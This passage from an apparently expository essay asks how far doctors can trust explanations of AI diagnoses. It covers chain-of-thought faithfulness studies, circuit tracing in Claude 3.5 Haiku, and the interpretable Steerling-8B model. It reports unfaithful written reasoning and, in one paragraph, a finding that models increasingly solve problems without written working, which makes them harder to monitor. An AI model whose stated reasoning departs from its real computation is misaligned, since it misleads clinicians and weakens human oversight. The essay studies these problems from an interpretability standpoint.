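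This figure needs careful interpretation, because two clinicians who reviewed a sample of the edited questions judged that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them. The models were therefore often right not to change their answer. A good doctor might not mention a changed age either, if it made no difference to the diagnosis. More tellingly, the same study found that deleting or corrupting steps in the reasoning left the models' accuracy unchanged, and that the models did no better when they reasoned in writing than when they answered directly. They evidently didn't need the steps to answer these questions. However, most of the models were small or fairly old, and the rate varied from 26% to 96% between models.

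Afolabi and colleagues hid the parts of each question that a model's reasoning had cited, one at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the cited steps often don't determine it. But a sound conclusion can hold without any one of the findings that support it. The seizure patient with three points on 2HELPS2B stayed in the high-risk category whichever finding was removed, though all three contributed to the score. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. For ChatGPT-5, which got 92 of the 100 questions right, the correction rate is based on only the eight it got wrong.

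Written steps are most informative when a model can't solve the problem without them, and the range of such problems is shrinking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models it had tested before was about six minutes. Many diagnostic questions probably take fewer steps than these mathematics problems, so a future model may be able to answer them without writing down the reasoning that a doctor wants to read.

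The text works better as a rationale. It can include the findings, how they support the diagnosis, why alternatives were ruled out and what remains uncertain. A doctor can check each of these points against the patient, regardless of how the model reached its answer. Checking still takes effort and knowledge, and in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses no more often with step-by-step reasoning than with almost no explanation.

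### Reading the steps inside the network

If the written steps are unreliable, researchers can look for the steps in the network's own calculations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute, whose many components each become active for a recognisable subject. For a given prompt, they then traced which words activated which components, and which components activated others on the way to the answer.

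One prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes. Asked for one more symptom the doctor should check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. The prompt did not name a diagnosis, but inside the network the findings had activated concepts related to preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Those concepts then activated others for further signs of preeclampsia, including vision problems and protein in the urine. Concepts related to gallbladder or bile duct disease, an alternative explanation, were also active.

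The team tested this account by suppressing the preeclampsia concepts inside the network. The model then stopped suggesting visual disturbances and proposed a symptom that better fitted the alternative diagnosis. This is good evidence that the unwritten diagnosis was a step towards the answer. SHAP could have assigned contributions to "30 weeks" and "162/98" in the same prompt, but it could not have revealed the step between the findings and the question. An obstetrician would also recognise that step, so in this case the model's procedure largely matches a medical rationale.

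This method comes closer than any other in the field to describing a large network's decision procedure, but the description is far from complete. It relies on a readable surrogate model that reproduces the original imperfectly, and it collects the differences in error terms that nobody can interpret. It also doesn't explain how the network chooses which earlier words to draw on at each point. Researchers still have to group and name the concepts by hand, and the team reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An intervention can confirm that preeclampsia mattered, but a doctor who wants to know whether the model also responded to, say, the patient's insurance status can't rule that out, because the effect could lie in the part the method leaves unexplained.

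A more modest use of internal calculations is to flag written reasoning that may be unfaithful. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compared faithful and unfaithful reasoning on algebra problems. Both followed a similar overall path through the network's layers but differed systematically at particular stages. A reliable detector built on such differences could warn a doctor to distrust a text, but it would not supply the missing steps.

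### Training a language model to be interpretable

Rudin's advice to build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes has seemed hard to apply to language models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to apply it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. They argue that explanation methods applied after training share a basic weakness, which is that the model was not trained to make the explanations true. For instance, a chain of thought may give a plausible reason unconnected to the computation that produced the answer.

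Steerling-8B has an extra layer of named concepts just before its output. Building it required training text labelled with the concepts in each passage, so the team extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a program that labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Because these concepts cannot capture everything in a text, the model also has an unlabelled channel for the rest.

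An ordinary language model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers $h$, and scores each possible next token $y$ by multiplying $h$ with a list of weights $W_y$. In Steerling-8B, $h$ is a sum of parts, one part $h_k$ for each active concept and a part $r$ for everything else. The score is therefore a sum as well:

$$\ell_y = h^\top W_y = \sum_k h_k^\top W_y + r^\top W_y$$

In an invented example, the word "preeclampsia" might get a score of 6.0, with 3.5 from a concept for complications of pregnancy, 1.5 from one for high blood pressure and 1.0 from the rest. The model adds these numbers to compute the score, whereas SHAP contributions come from averaging over altered copies of the case. Removing the first concept at this layer lowers the score by exactly 3.5. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes, without retraining it.

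Steerling-8B also addresses a problem with how LIME and SHAP remove features. They do this to models that were never trained on records with gaps, which is how impossible patients arise. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in text with randomly hidden words, so it learned a way to represent missing information. Hiding a word to measure its importance therefore gives the model an input like those it was trained on.

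The loss in performance appears to be moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used roughly two to 16 times as much computing power in training. In experiments with models of different sizes, the concept layer reduced performance only slightly, and the loss did not grow with scale. These results are encouraging for Rudin's position, although eight billion parameters is small by current standards and the model was trained on web text, code, mathematics and academic prose, not patient records.

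The exact sum covers only the last stage of the computation. The many layers that turn the patient's findings into active concepts are still an ordinary network, so a doctor could see that "high blood pressure" added 1.5, but not how the model arrived at that concept or whether it had misread a note about the patient's mother. The named concepts also explain less of an answer when the unlabelled part is larger. Steerling-8B thus provides something like a faithful feature attribution in medical vocabulary, which is easier to question than a list of words or pixels. The model can also identify training text related to its output, which a doctor could use to judge whether the answer resembles a textbook or an online forum. The doctor would still have to find the evidence for the diagnosis in the patient.
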